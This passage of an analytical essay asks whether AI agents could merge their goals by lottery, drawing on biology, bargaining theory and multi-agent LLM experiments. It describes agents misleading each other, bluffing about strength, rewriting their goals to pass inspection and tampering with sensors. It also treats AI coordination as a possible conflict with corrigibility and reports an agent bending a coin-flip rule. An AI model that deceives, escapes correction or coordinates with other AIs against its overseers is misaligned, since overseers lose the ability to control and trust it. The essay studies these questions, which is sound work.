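The philosopher Brian Skyrms has shown how fairness of another kind can evolve without agreement. In an example from the first chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), two people must divide a cake to which neither has a special claim. Each writes down the percentage they want. If the percentages add up to more than 100, neither gets any cake.

Almost everyone asks for half the cake, but rational self-interest doesn't explain why. If you expect me to claim two-thirds, your best claim is one-third, and my best reply to one-third is two-thirds. Every pair of positive claims that adds up to 100 percent is stable in this way. Harsanyi's veil doesn't explain the choice of half either. If a fair coin will decide who gets which portion and I care only about how much cake I get on average, a 99–1 split is as good to me as an equal one.

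Skyrms then replaced the two people with a large population. Individuals meet in random pairs, each makes a fixed claim that its offspring inherit, and cake stands for offspring. If everyone claims 60 percent, nobody gets anything, and a mutant that claims a little under 40 percent does better. If everyone claims 30 percent, a mutant that claims slightly more does better. A lone mutant can do better unless everyone claims 50 percent or everyone claims 100 percent. A population claiming 100 percent is still unstable, because everyone in it gets nothing and a few mutants claiming 45 percent would do better whenever they met one another.

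Skyrms calls this setting the Darwinian veil of ignorance, because a strategy's success depends on which strategies it meets, not on who is using them. Okasha notes that this veil has no particular connection to the one in meiosis. The population arrives at equal shares because any other claim fails when everyone makes it, not because a coin toss decides who gets the cake.

Skyrms's book also discusses why most mammals have roughly equal numbers of males and females. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot took this balance as evidence of divine providence, since it gave every man a wife. But the balance also holds in species where one male can mate with twenty females and many males never breed. Darwin found the explanation and later withdrew it, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher completed it. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring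 than the average female. Parents who tend to produce sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce.

Selection equalises parents' total investment in each sex, though the result looks like a fair arrangement. If a son needed half as much investment as a daughter, selection would favour two sons for every daughter. An agreement to toss a fair coin would not shift with the investment required unless the parties renegotiated it.

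Equal division of the cake can also fail to evolve. Suppose that half the population claims one-third and half claims two-thirds. Modest members always get one-third. Greedy members get two-thirds when they meet a modest partner, which happens half the time, so they also average one-third. A mutant that claimed one-half would succeed only against modest partners and average one-quarter, so it would die out. The population can stay in this state, where everyone averages less than under equal division.

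Sorting can free it. Let e be the extra chance that an individual meets its own type, over and above what random pairing gives. The modest and greedy types settle at proportions where a greedy individual still meets a modest one half the time. A rare mutant that claims one-half then gets half the cake from these modest partners and from its own kind, for an average of

½ × ½ + e × ½ = ¼ + e/2.

This exceeds one-third when e is greater than one-sixth, so whether equal division takes over from such a mixture depends on who meets whom. Sorting of this kind is plausible among relatives who stay close together, but greedy individuals that could pick their partners would look for modest ones, which would work against that sorting.

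The model also has only two parties. In a review of the book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1999) noted Skyrms's admission that he had no good account of how coalitions form, although they may be crucial when more than two people bargain. Merging AI agents would be doing something close to forming a coalition, so the cake model leaves out much of what a forecast about them would need. Skyrms did not offer his models as advice either. He said in a Tanner lecture (Skyrms 2007) that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do". It investigates how the contracts we observe could have evolved and what others are possible.

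### Selection on AI agents

Supporters of the precedent can reply that AI agents are products of selection too. Training changes a model's behaviour towards whatever scores well, developers decide which models to release, and customers decide which ones to keep using. If selection made meiosis fair, these pressures may do the same for AI agents.

Whether selection makes AI agents willing to share power by lot depends on what training, developers and customers each reward. Training rewards success on the tasks that developers set, so it would produce this willingness only if it raised the score. When developers choose between models, they can reject one because of what they expect it to do. This is deliberation by people, and it could favour fair agents if the developers wanted them. Customers tend to keep an agent that serves them well, whatever its effects on everyone else.

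Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the third kind of pressure in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They begin with a real example of the effects of competition between AI systems, in which so many programs collecting training data for language models accessed small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

The researchers used three smaller commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn the description into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

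Players took part in three games of 20 rounds each and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In one game, they harvested a shared resource that regrew if they held back. By the game's formulas, if all players showed restraint until the final round and then took everything, each would get 42 units. If they all harvested at the full rate in the first round, each would get 4 and the resource would be gone for good. In another game, players contributed to a common fund, which was doubled and divided equally. In the third, at least half of the players had to contribute to prevent a disaster.

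To add selection, the team simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. After each assistant had played four games, each user compared results with another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude. The copying was fairly noisy. Under the standard formula and the team's settings, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer who is more successful by the largest possible margin only about 73 percent of the time.

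In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population ended up with low total payoffs. One reason size matters is that a player who contributes 1 unit to the common fund gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Earlier experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, and by Willis's group, had put language-model strategies under similar selection in small populations playing two-player games. In those games, agents can build reputations or reciprocate each other's behavior. Willis and colleagues note that these methods are harder to apply in larger groups.

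The agents couldn't communicate or merge, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would accept a lottery. The models also used little reasoning effort, to keep costs down, and the researchers describe their results as a guide to the direction of selection, not a forecast. But the results count against relying on selection to make AI agents fair. In these games, selection favored agents that did well for their own users, and nothing equivalent to meiosis tied one user's success to another's.

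Selection might still favour a readiness to merge by lottery if many pairs of AI agents came into conflict and developers copied the dispositions of the agents that reached their goals most often. With the invented odds from the paperclip example, each agent reaches its goal about 47 percent of the time if both would accept a lottery, and 40 percent of the time if either would refuse, because they then fight. The readiness to accept would therefore spread, as long as no agent could accept the draw and cheat after losing.

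Selection requires many separate conflicts whose results affect which agents come next. Dai's two AIs have the whole accessible universe at stake, and they might merge only once. Selection would then have no past mergers to act on, so the agents would have to rely on foresight.

Selection may, however, favour agents with good foresight. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes simulated agents, not language models, that infer what others want and believe from their behaviour. In an evolutionary competition, they beat existing strategies that follow fixed rules, and they sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and levels of noise. If competition produces such AI agents, they may well consider a lottery, but they will judge it by their own goals and by what they expect the other side to do.

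## The case that AI agents could agree on a lottery without any precedent

Genomes took many generations of selection to reach even odds, but an agent that can predict how a fight would go can compare it with a coin toss and agree to the toss if that looks better. Some people who expect AI agents to merge would therefore say that the biology hardly matters. Towns settle tied elections by drawing lots, an idea that didn't come from genetics.

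Agents could arrive at a lottery by reasoning, as this third view holds. But agents that can foresee the result of a fight can also bargain over the lottery's odds, which alleles can't do.

### How two AIs could build a third

The view depends on AIs being able to make binding deals. Dai relied on the jointly built successor to make the deal binding. The AIs could also stay separate and each rewrite itself to pursue the same compromise, as long as each could check the other's rewrite.

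Checking is difficult, because an AI that shows a rival its source code could show fake code. Tim Freeman, who discussed mergers on the same mailing list as Dai, suggested that the AI that has to prove what code it runs could agree to be replaced. Both sides watch the construction of a new AI that runs the agreed code. The old AI then shuts down, and its resources go to the new one. The rival has to trust only what it saw during the construction, not what the old AI said about itself.

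Developers might not leave their AIs free to merge goals. Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't. According to the post, the ability to coordinate with other AIs will probably be an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so developers who want to keep control may have to give up some of that advantage.

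### Why dividing a dollar calls for a draw

A participant in a later online discussion of mergers split every conflict into two problems, bargaining and enforcement. The two sides have to agree on which outcome to aim for, among those where neither can gain without the other losing, and then make sure both get there without cheating. The participant thought AIs would find enforcement easy enough, by methods such as joint construction, and that bargaining was the hard part. Someone else in these discussions disagreed, pointing to large companies, which lose a great deal to shirking, monitoring and office politics because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

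The same participant would have the successor maximise a weighted sum, but wouldn't let the bargaining fix the weights. Instead, the two sides would bargain over the odds of a draw, and the draw would pick the weights. The reason is easiest to see when two agents divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to the amount. If the first agent gets x and the second gets 1 − x, a successor with equal weights gives the division a value of

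½ × x + ½ × (1 − x) = ½,

whatever x is. It is indifferent between an even split and giving the whole dollar to either side. If the first agent's weight is 0.51, the value becomes 0.49 + 0.02x, so the successor gives that agent everything. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split, or a 60–40 one.

Choosing the weights by lottery solves this. If the first agent's weight is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.49, each side gets half a dollar on average, and the agents can reach any other average split by changing the odds.

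The agents could also solve the dollar case by writing an even split into the successor as a fixed rule. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests altering the agents' utility functions very slightly instead. If each extra cent were worth slightly less than the one before, a successor that gave both agents equal weight would choose the even split without a rule. Neither solution helps the paperclip and staple AIs, because each fails if it gets only half the universe.

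So agents with foresight might often merge their goals but rarely do it by lottery. One forum participant expected realistic agents to have preferences complex enough that a fixed compromise would usually be best.

### Odds that follow strength

Unlike Harsanyi's observer, AI agents know who they are, and they may also know how strong they are. An agent with a 30 percent chance of winning a fight gains from any lottery that gives it better odds, but an agent with a 70 percent chance would refuse a fair coin flip. If these two meet, no lottery can make both better off, since their chances already add up to 100 percent.

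The agents have something to bargain over only if fighting is wasteful. Suppose the stronger agent would win 65 percent of the time and the weaker 25 percent, with a 10 percent chance that the fight ruins both. If the successor is certain to achieve whichever goal it is given, both agents do better with a lottery than with a fight as long as the stronger agent's chance of winning the lottery is between 65 and 75 percent. An even coin is still outside that range.

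Someone in the online discussion of mergers gave a similar example with two countries. If they went to war, country A would have a 90 percent chance of conquering country B, and the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. If they could rely on each other to respect the result, they could instead roll a ten-sided die that gave A the same chance of winning, and each would save a trillion dollars.

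Under fair meiosis, alleles A and a have equal odds of being passed on, even if A builds a stronger heart. In a lottery between AI agents, anything that made one agent more dangerous would improve its odds. The lottery might well keep the peace, but it would rarely give the agents equal odds, as fair meiosis does for alleles.

Agents could come closer to even odds if they made the deal before they knew who was stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future where the United States and China agree to share future resources while both are unsure which would otherwise dominate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) This partial veil of ignorance lifts as the parties learn more. Even at the start, a party with a private reason to expect victory would hold out for better terms.

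A designer could also impose even odds. One forum post describes a way to build an AI that represents a group of people. The designer creates one AI for each person, gives it that person's utility function, and sets a date when a random draw will let one of the AIs take over. Until then, the AIs can negotiate. An AI that rejects every offer still has its equal chance in the draw, so any agreement has to be at least as good as that chance for every AI. Nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. This resembles meiosis more than a deal between rivals does, because the even odds are in place before bargaining starts. But it requires a designer with power over all the AIs, and two independent agents on the brink of war don't have one.

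### Threats, bluffs and commitments

Foresight gives agents a reason to avoid a wasteful fight, but it also lets each exploit the other's wish to avoid one. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI would each have a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and a successor would be certain to succeed. Each would then accept any lottery that gave it more than a 40 percent chance, so neither could get more than 60 percent. Now suppose the staple AI builds a weapon that would cut the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war to 20 percent without improving the staple AI's own. The paperclip AI would then accept a 25 percent chance in the lottery, so the staple AI could ask for 75 percent.

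The staple AI gains from the weapon without using it. The participant who separated bargaining from enforcement thought the hardest part of the problem was distinguishing bargaining from extortion. Agents that expect such tactics also have a reason to arm themselves before negotiating, which uses up some of the resources the merger was supposed to save.

Agents can also gain by restricting their own later choices. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, considers AIs that can make commitments others can verify. In its model, each agent chooses a program to bargain on its behalf. A program can be conditional, so it might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if the two disagree. Once each side knows the other's program, the programs state their demands. If one insists on 50 percent and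 the other on 70, neither demand can change, and each agent does whatever it had planned to do without a deal, which could be to start a conflict.

An agent in this model may even choose not to find out what the other has committed to. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his commitment, he can't use it to pressure her. The risk is that Bob reasons the same way and chooses not to find out what Alice has committed to.

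AIs could use the same tactics when bargaining over the odds of a merger lottery. For example, the two AIs that would each win a war 40 percent of the time might each have a choice between accepting a fair coin and committing in advance to odds of 55 percent for itself. The table shows each AI's chance of reaching its goal.

| | Staple AI accepts a fair coin | Staple AI commits to 55% |
|---|---|---|
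| Paperclip AI accepts a fair coin | Paperclips 50%, staples 50% | Paperclips 45%, staples 55% |
| Paperclip AI commits to 55% | Paperclips 55%, staples 45% | War: 40% each |

Each AI does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to commit. If both think so, both commit and they go to war, although both would have preferred a coin flip. The 2026 post doesn't assume that agents will anticipate each other correctly, so it allows for this kind of failure. But it leaves out private information, reputations and the strategic choices of human developers.

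The post gives a strong norm of impartiality in bargaining as one example of a partial commitment. Developers could write this norm into a document that specifies how a model should behave and that outsiders can audit. An AI with such a norm might be unable to hold out for 55 percent. As in fair meiosis, the rule would be in place before the rivals met.

Agreement is also harder if an AI exaggerates its strength or hides an advantage that would be worthless if the other side knew about it. The political scientist James Fearon concluded that rationally led states go to war mainly because they have private information or can't commit to a bargain. Forum participants have suggested that two AIs could simulate their war, or fight it in one percent of the universe, and agree beforehand to accept the result. One AI could also promise the other a larger share if a secret advantage passed an inspection.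 Critics replied that merely revealing that a secret advantage exists can weaken it, and that the advantage might be a way to cheat on such promises.

Agents might misreport their goals too. In one forum example, an agent demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. Even if the claim starts as a lie, the agent could rewrite itself to make it true. Its code would then pass any inspection, and joint construction would only confirm the new goal.

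A lottery removes one reason to lie. In a weighted-sum merger, an agent that multiplied all its reported utilities by ten would get more of what it wanted. In a merger lottery, the successor maximises only the winner's utility function, and multiplying that function by ten doesn't change what the successor chooses. But each agent still has a reason to lie about its strength, because strength determines its odds of winning.

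Some alleles harm their rivals, but they can't offer to stop in exchange for better odds, pretend to be stronger than they are, or refuse to be in the body until the terms improve.

### Betting on what the successor will see

Critch's main result gives parties who disagree about the facts a reason to want something other than fixed odds. For example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree about whether the cake will have a red or green tint to the robot's sensors. Alice gives red a 90 percent chance and green a 10 percent chance, and Bob believes the reverse.

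If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an even split because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

A successor with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, it halves the cake whatever it sees. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake every time, and if it is lower, Bob does. Critch proved that a successor has to do two things to leave no gains of this kind unused. It must judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the successor then observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights w₁ and w₂ and had given the observation probabilities p₁ and p₂, the new weights are in the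 ratio

w₁ × p₁ : w₂ × p₂.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red tint changes the ratio of their weights to 0.9 to 0.1. The robot then values giving Alice the whole cake at 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it at 20 and giving it all to Bob at 3, so it gives Alice the whole cake. Over time, the weights shift towards whoever predicts better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

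Alice and Bob can't both be right, because together they expect 54 from an arrangement that always yields 30. Halving the cake would yield 40. If the tint were equally likely to be red or green, each would average 15 under the arrangement, compared with a guaranteed 20 from an even split. Two parties who look ahead using mistaken beliefs can therefore both choose a gamble that makes them worse off on average.

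In fair meiosis, nothing that happens during a body's life changes the odds. With shifting weights, Alice gains if the robot sees red, whether or not this helps anyone else. If she still had access to the robot's sensors, she would have a reason to tamper with them.

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes, which rules out bluffing. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only Alice satisfies it too, but Bob wouldn't agree to build one. As Critch notes, each party compares a deal with the best it could get without one, so strength limits the acceptable terms here too.

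### Agents without a separate utility function

These arguments all represent an agent's goals as a numerical utility function. Critics object that a real AI system's goals may be scattered through its neural network and hard to separate from the rest of it, so two such systems would have no utility functions to add together. Defenders reply that AIs may learn to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, or may negotiate a successor's values without a formula.

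A lottery requires less of the agents than a weighted sum of their goals does. The winner can keep its network unchanged and take over the pooled resources, so nobody has to extract a goal and combine it with another. Each agent needs to know only whether it prefers the lottery to the alternative, though its preferences must be consistent enough that the answer doesn't change from day to day.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. When asked to choose between different states of the world, larger models were less often indifferent and less often had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. A utility function fitted to a model's choices also described those choices more accurately when the model was larger.

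This makes it more plausible that AI agents could judge a lottery sensibly. It only partly answers the critics, because two agents couldn't extract and merge a formula that merely describes their choices from outside. Answering questions about states of the world is also very different from staking everything one owns on a coin toss.

### How language models bargain

If AI agents preferred fair outcomes for their own sake, a strong agent might accept an even coin toss even if it could refuse. Some evidence suggests that they might have this preference. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, that compare language models with people in strategic games. In bargaining, cooperation and coordination games, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing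 only their own choice.

These tendencies can conflict. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so a self-interested player keeps it all. In a 2023 study covered by the review, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 divided the money more fairly than people did. Foresight can't explain that generosity, since the other player had no way to retaliate. According to the review, readers can rarely work out from the published studies how large the differences were, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

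When one side knows something the other doesn't, even theory doesn't always predict honesty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language-model agents bargain over supply contracts and compared their behaviour with an existing mathematical model. The main experiment covered 16 combinations of two buyer types, two orders of making offers and four patience settings. In the model, rational buyers either tell the truth or pool, depending on how patient the two sides are. Pooling means that different types of buyer act alike so that the seller can't tell them apart.

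The researchers also warn against reading the agents' shares of the gains as evidence of a built-in bargaining style, because the prompts assigned each agent a role. The terms an agent accepts in a merger lottery may therefore depend on the instructions of whoever deployed it.

Most such experiments give agents no opportunity to suggest a lottery. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents in four standard dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers chose the mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. In *Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, some agents proposed a lottery themselves. Each agent acted for a person, and two of those people, both data scientists, couldn't both get what they wanted.

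In 11 of 80 runs of one version, an agent mentioned flipping a coin or drawing lots. Four of these runs used the model Kimi K3, three used Qwen 3.8 Flash, and the remaining four used three other models. The suggestion usually came from Dan's agent. A coin flip carried a 50 percent chance of the outcome that Alice's and Carol's agents were trying to prevent. The agents flipped a coin in only two runs.

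More often an agent refused, and *Trilemma* found that agents also misled each other while refusing. In a related experiment, the chair of the discussion proposed a draw and Claude Opus 5 answered, "I do not consent to the lot." Such refusals are expected from an agent that thinks it has a better than 50 percent chance of getting its way by continuing to argue. In another version of the test, Carol's agent revealed something about a colleague that it had first decided to withhold, because it judged that a coin flip would probably do more harm than the disclosure.

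One group of agents using Qwen 3.8 Flash had a rule for the coin flip but disagreed about how to apply it. The rule depended on which message came first after a 9:50 deadline. Bob's agent changed its interpretation of which message that was, and Alice's and Dan's agents checked the timestamps.

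## Do even odds align goals as they align gene copies?

Supporters of the precedent rely on the fact that an allele under fair meiosis gets half of the body's gametes on average, so it can gain only if the body leaves more of them. If the same arithmetic works for goals, the precedent has some force even if genes and AI agents arrive at a lottery in different ways. Much of the arithmetic does apply to goals, even when the odds are uneven, but it also depends on features of gene copies that goals often lack.

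### A fixed share is enough

Let W be the number of successful gametes that a body leaves, and let k be the share of them that carry a particular allele. The allele's expected number of copies is

k × W.

An allele that can't change k can do better only by raising W, whether or not k is one half. Suppose that allele a always got 30 percent of the gametes and neither allele could change that. If the body left 10 gametes, a would have 3 copies on average and A would have 7. If it left 12, they would have 3.6 and 8.4. Both would gain by a fifth, so both would still do best when the body left the most gametes.

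In a conference talk, *Randomization and the alignment of biological interests*, Martens (2013) argued that the draw needs to take away the parties' control over the outcome but does not need to be fair. If it takes away that control, even a significantly biased draw can give them a stable common interest "under the right conditions".

One condition is that k really is out of reach. The biologist Steven Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled groups whose members can compete for larger shares. Each member has a level of competitiveness z, and the group's average is z̄. If nothing represses competition and competing has no direct cost, a member's success is

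(z / z̄) × (1 − z̄).

The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources, where 1 is an equal share. The second is the group's output, which competition reduces. In a large group where everyone has a z of 0.2, each member gets 0.8. A single member that raised its z to 0.4 would double its share and get about 1.6, but if every member did the same, each would get only 0.6. When something represses competition completely, everyone's share stays at 1, and a member can gain only by increasing the group's output. Frank traces this idea to the biologist Egbert Leigh, who applied it to fair meiosis in 1971.

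Frank's full formula has another factor, for what a member has left after giving up some of its own success to help the group. This sacrifice makes the size of k matter. Suppose a party must give up 1 unit of its own success to raise W by 2. A party with a 70 percent share would get back 1.4 and do it, but a party with a 30 percent share would get back only 0.6 and hold back. An allele has nothing to hold back, since it has no success apart from the body's. An AI agent has assets of its own until it hands them over, so an agent with poor odds might contribute less than it could.

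In genomes, even odds also make selection favour the alleles that are best for the body, an effect that has nothing to do with common interests. Suppose everyone in a population is AA and leaves ten gametes, five for each copy of A. A new allele, a, appears and raises the output of Aa bodies to sixteen. Under fair meiosis, a gets into eight gametes, more than the five for an ordinary copy of A, so it spreads. With a 30 percent share, it would get into only 4.8 and would die out despite its benefit to the body. A merger lottery between two AIs doesn't select in this way, so uneven odds would do less harm there.

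Bargaining would probably give a stronger agent better odds, but by the k × W argument this need not destroy the common interest. Suppose the staple AI has a 30 percent chance of winning the draw, and the successor has an 80 percent chance of achieving whichever goal it ends up with. The staple AI then has a 24 percent chance of getting its way, and the paperclip AI has a 56 percent chance. If the successor's chance of success rose to 90 percent, their chances would rise to 27 and 63 percent. Both AIs therefore want a capable successor, although one of them is far more likely to benefit.

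This calculation assumes that anything that makes the successor more capable helps both goals equally. A stronger heart helps gametes that carry A as much as those that carry a, but an AI's assets can be more useful for one goal than for the other. Suppose the two AIs can invest in one project before the draw. Power stations would raise the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent for either goal. A staple factory would raise it to 95 percent for staples and leave it at 80 percent for paperclips.

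| | Staple AI's chance with power stations | Staple AI's chance with a staple factory | Paperclip AI's chance with power stations | Paperclip AI's chance with a staple factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 30–70 | 27% | 28.5% | 63% | 56% |
| Even odds | 45% | 47.5% | 45% | 40% |

The AIs disagree about the investment in both rows, so making the odds even doesn't help. A fair coin toss can still leave them with reasons to prepare for different futures. In a genome, an effect that helped only the gametes carrying A would raise A's share and make A a meiotic driver, so meiosis with even odds excludes such effects by definition.

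### A thousand coins or one

Meiosis makes a separate draw for every gamete. If an Aa body leaves 1,000 successful gametes, A gets into 500 of them on average. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16.

In about 95 percent of such bodies, A gets between 469 and 531. If a single draw decided all 1,000 gametes, A would get either 0 or 1,000, though its average would still be 500.

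An allele that does best by maximizing its average number of copies gains equally from a larger W under either system. Okasha (2012) points out that his result about Harsanyi's observer holds for any draw that would look the same if A and a swapped places, including a single coin for all the gametes. He asks why evolution didn't align the alleles' interests this way and says he doesn't know. Separate coins may be the easiest way to treat the alleles equally, or their independence may have its own advantage.

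Separate draws may have the advantage of protecting new mutations. A useful mutation that first appears in a body with ten successful gametes has about a one in a thousand chance of being absent from all ten. If a single coin flip decided all ten, the mutation would be lost half the time.

Okasha also notes that we learn less from one gamete when each is drawn separately. If the first carries A, we know nothing more about the second. If a single coin toss decides them all, we can infer what the others carry from the first, and an allele that missed the first can gain nothing from the rest.

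For a common allele in a large population, the difference hardly matters. Suppose 10,000 Aa bodies each leave 1,000 gametes, and each body tosses one coin to decide which allele all its gametes carry. A would average 5 million copies, with a standard deviation of only 50,000, or one percent, because the bodies that passed on no copies of A would nearly balance those that passed on only A.

Losses and gains offset each other like this only when an allele has many carriers and chance affects each one independently. If a single coin toss each generation decided whether all carriers left four copies each or all left none, they would leave two on average, but the first losing toss would eliminate the allele. An allele with only one carrier would face the same risk even if each body had a separate toss.

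A merger lottery is a single draw too, with no other draws to offset a loss. An agent with a utility function still ranks gambles by the average value it places on the outcomes, not by the average amount of steel or energy it would receive. Two agents with equal chances of winning the same universe can therefore rate the coin toss very differently.

### The shape of the goals

An agent that values its share of the universe by the square root of that share would value a coin toss for the whole universe the same as a guaranteed quarter of it. Two such agents would therefore do as well by each taking a quarter and leaving the other half unused as they would by tossing the coin.

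The coin toss is more attractive with other goals. The table compares three ways to share the universe between two equally strong agents with the same kind of goal. In the middle column, the agents divide the universe into 1,000 equal plots and toss a separate coin for each, just as chance decides separately which gene copy each gamete gets.

| Value that each agent places on a share x | A certain half | 1,000 coins, one for each plot | One coin for everything |
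|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 if x is at least 60 percent, otherwise 0 | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.50 |

The last row describes Dai's paperclip and staple AIs. If a separate coin toss decided each of 1,000 plots, each AI would nearly always get close to half the universe, which is useless to both. The chance that a particular AI would win at least 60 percent of the plots is less than one in a billion. With ten larger plots it would be about 38 percent, and with a single toss for everything it is 50 percent. An engineer who copied meiosis would ruin this merger, because meiosis works like many separate coin tosses and these AIs need a single one.

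Whether an agent does better with extremes or with the middle depends on how its valuation curves. The average value of the extremes is lower than the value of the middle if each further bit of the universe is worth less than the last, as in the first row, and higher if each further bit is worth more. The same mathematics underlies Faria and Gardner's finding that ignorance of kinship can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the shape of a curve.

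One writer on coalitions of agents objects that choosing a leader at random achieves far less than the members could achieve together. This is true of agents with square-root goals, but not of Dai's AIs, who can't both succeed under any arrangement. Forecasting merger lotteries therefore requires judging which kind of goal advanced AIs are likely to have, and fair meiosis provides no evidence about this.

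A mix can still be better than a lottery for both AIs when one is stronger. In one well-known example, two AIs with a 60 percent and a 40 percent chance of winning a conflict agree to build a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, the mix is worth 0.77 to the stronger AI and 0.63 to the weaker one. A 60–40 lottery would be worth 0.6 to the stronger AI and 0.4 to the weaker one.

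Agents that value every bit of the universe equally, as in the second row, have no reason to prefer either a coin toss or an even split for its own sake. A participant in an online discussion of mergers argued that such agents could still gain from an all-or-nothing arrangement if they didn't know whose goal would be easier to satisfy. Suppose the universe would yield 110 units of whichever product turned out to be easier to make, or 100 units of the other. Each agent thinks its own product is equally likely to be the easier one. If the successor makes only the easier product, each agent expects 55 units. If it splits the universe evenly, each expects 52.5. The agents' uncertainty about which product is easier to make replaces the coin toss, and this arrangement produces 110 units in total, compared with 105 from the split.

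Two agents with different attitudes to risk can also disagree about what to do before the draw. Suppose they have pooled their resources, and the winner will get the whole pool. They must choose between a safe plan that leaves 100 units in the pool and a risky one that is equally likely to leave 40 or 170. If one agent values resources in direct proportion to the amount, it will prefer the risky plan, which is worth 105 to it, compared with 100 for the safe plan. If the other values them by the square root of the amount, it will prefer the safe plan, which is worth 10 to it, compared with about 9.7 for the risky plan. Each agent must multiply both values by its chance of winning, but this doesn't change which plan it prefers.

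Each agent's odds multiply both values it is comparing, so changing the odds can't make the agents agree. They all want a larger pool but don't favor the same gambles. This conflict doesn't arise between two alleles at one locus, because in a large population with independent risks, selection on both depends on their average number of copies. Even odds therefore align goals as closely as they align gene copies only when the agents also have the same attitude to risk or the results of their plans are certain.

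### When the draw takes place

A body does its work before meiosis determines whether a gamete carries allele A or a, so both alleles have a stake in whatever the body achieves until its last gamete forms.

In the merger lottery, the draw happens before the successor starts work, so from then on k is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. In meiosis, both alleles benefit from keeping the body healthy, but an allele in the loser's position no longer would. The successor may not need the losing AI's help, though, because that AI has already handed over its power.

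The AIs could make the merger more like meiosis by pooling their assets first and holding the lottery later. The successor might spend a century gathering energy and building computers, which would be useful for either goal, and only then toss the coin. With even odds, each AI would have a half share in the results throughout the century.

The delay doesn't automatically produce anything extra, though, because the winner of an early draw could use the pooled assets to gather the same energy and build the same computers. A late draw is better only if both AIs have something to contribute that they can't hand over, such as skills nobody knows how to extract from their neural networks. Suppose the successor would have a 90 percent chance of success if both AIs helped and 80 percent if only the winner did. With a fair coin, each AI's chance of getting its way would be 45 percent if they drew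 late and 40 percent if they drew early. Alleles are always in this situation, since an allele can't pass its abilities to a rival and leave the body.

If the draw happens late, the AIs also have to decide what the successor should want until then. They could, for example, have it gather resources until a certain date and then pursue the goal chosen by a coin flip. A weighted sum of the two original goals wouldn't work, because the successor would skip the draw and pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed.

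Gathering resources resembles a body making gametes without regard to which alleles they carry. But the AIs would have to agree on what counts as a resource, because the best materials for paperclips may not be the best for staples. They would also have to wait for the lottery, and in the meantime either AI could gain by tilting the odds in its favour. The larger the pool of resources became, the more it could gain.

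Waiting gives the AIs a chance to find something better than the draw. In one proposed scheme, a designer gives each person an AI and sets a date for choosing one of the AIs at random. The person who proposed it expected the AIs to negotiate a joint plan before then, so that it would make no difference which one was drawn. Two AIs with square-root goals could replace the coin toss with an even split. The paperclip and staple AIs would find no split better than the draw, so they would go ahead with it. An early draw would remove the chance to negotiate, since the winner would have no reason to give anything back.

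Drawing late would make the merger more like meiosis in one respect, because both sides would keep a share in the work. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the successor needs both sides and whether the two sides can keep the draw honest for that long.

### Adding up copies and adding up utilities

Biologists can add up copies of A and a because each counts as one gamete, but there is no natural way to add up two AI agents' utilities. Suppose the paperclip AI's utility function runs from 0 to 100 and the staple AI's from 0 to 1. If a successor simply added them, complete success with staples would count only as much as a one percent chance of complete success with paperclips. Rescaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 is a convention and doesn't show which AI cares more. The weighted average that Dai proposed in 2008 needs an agreed way to set the weights, and different scales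 require different weights to produce the same decisions.

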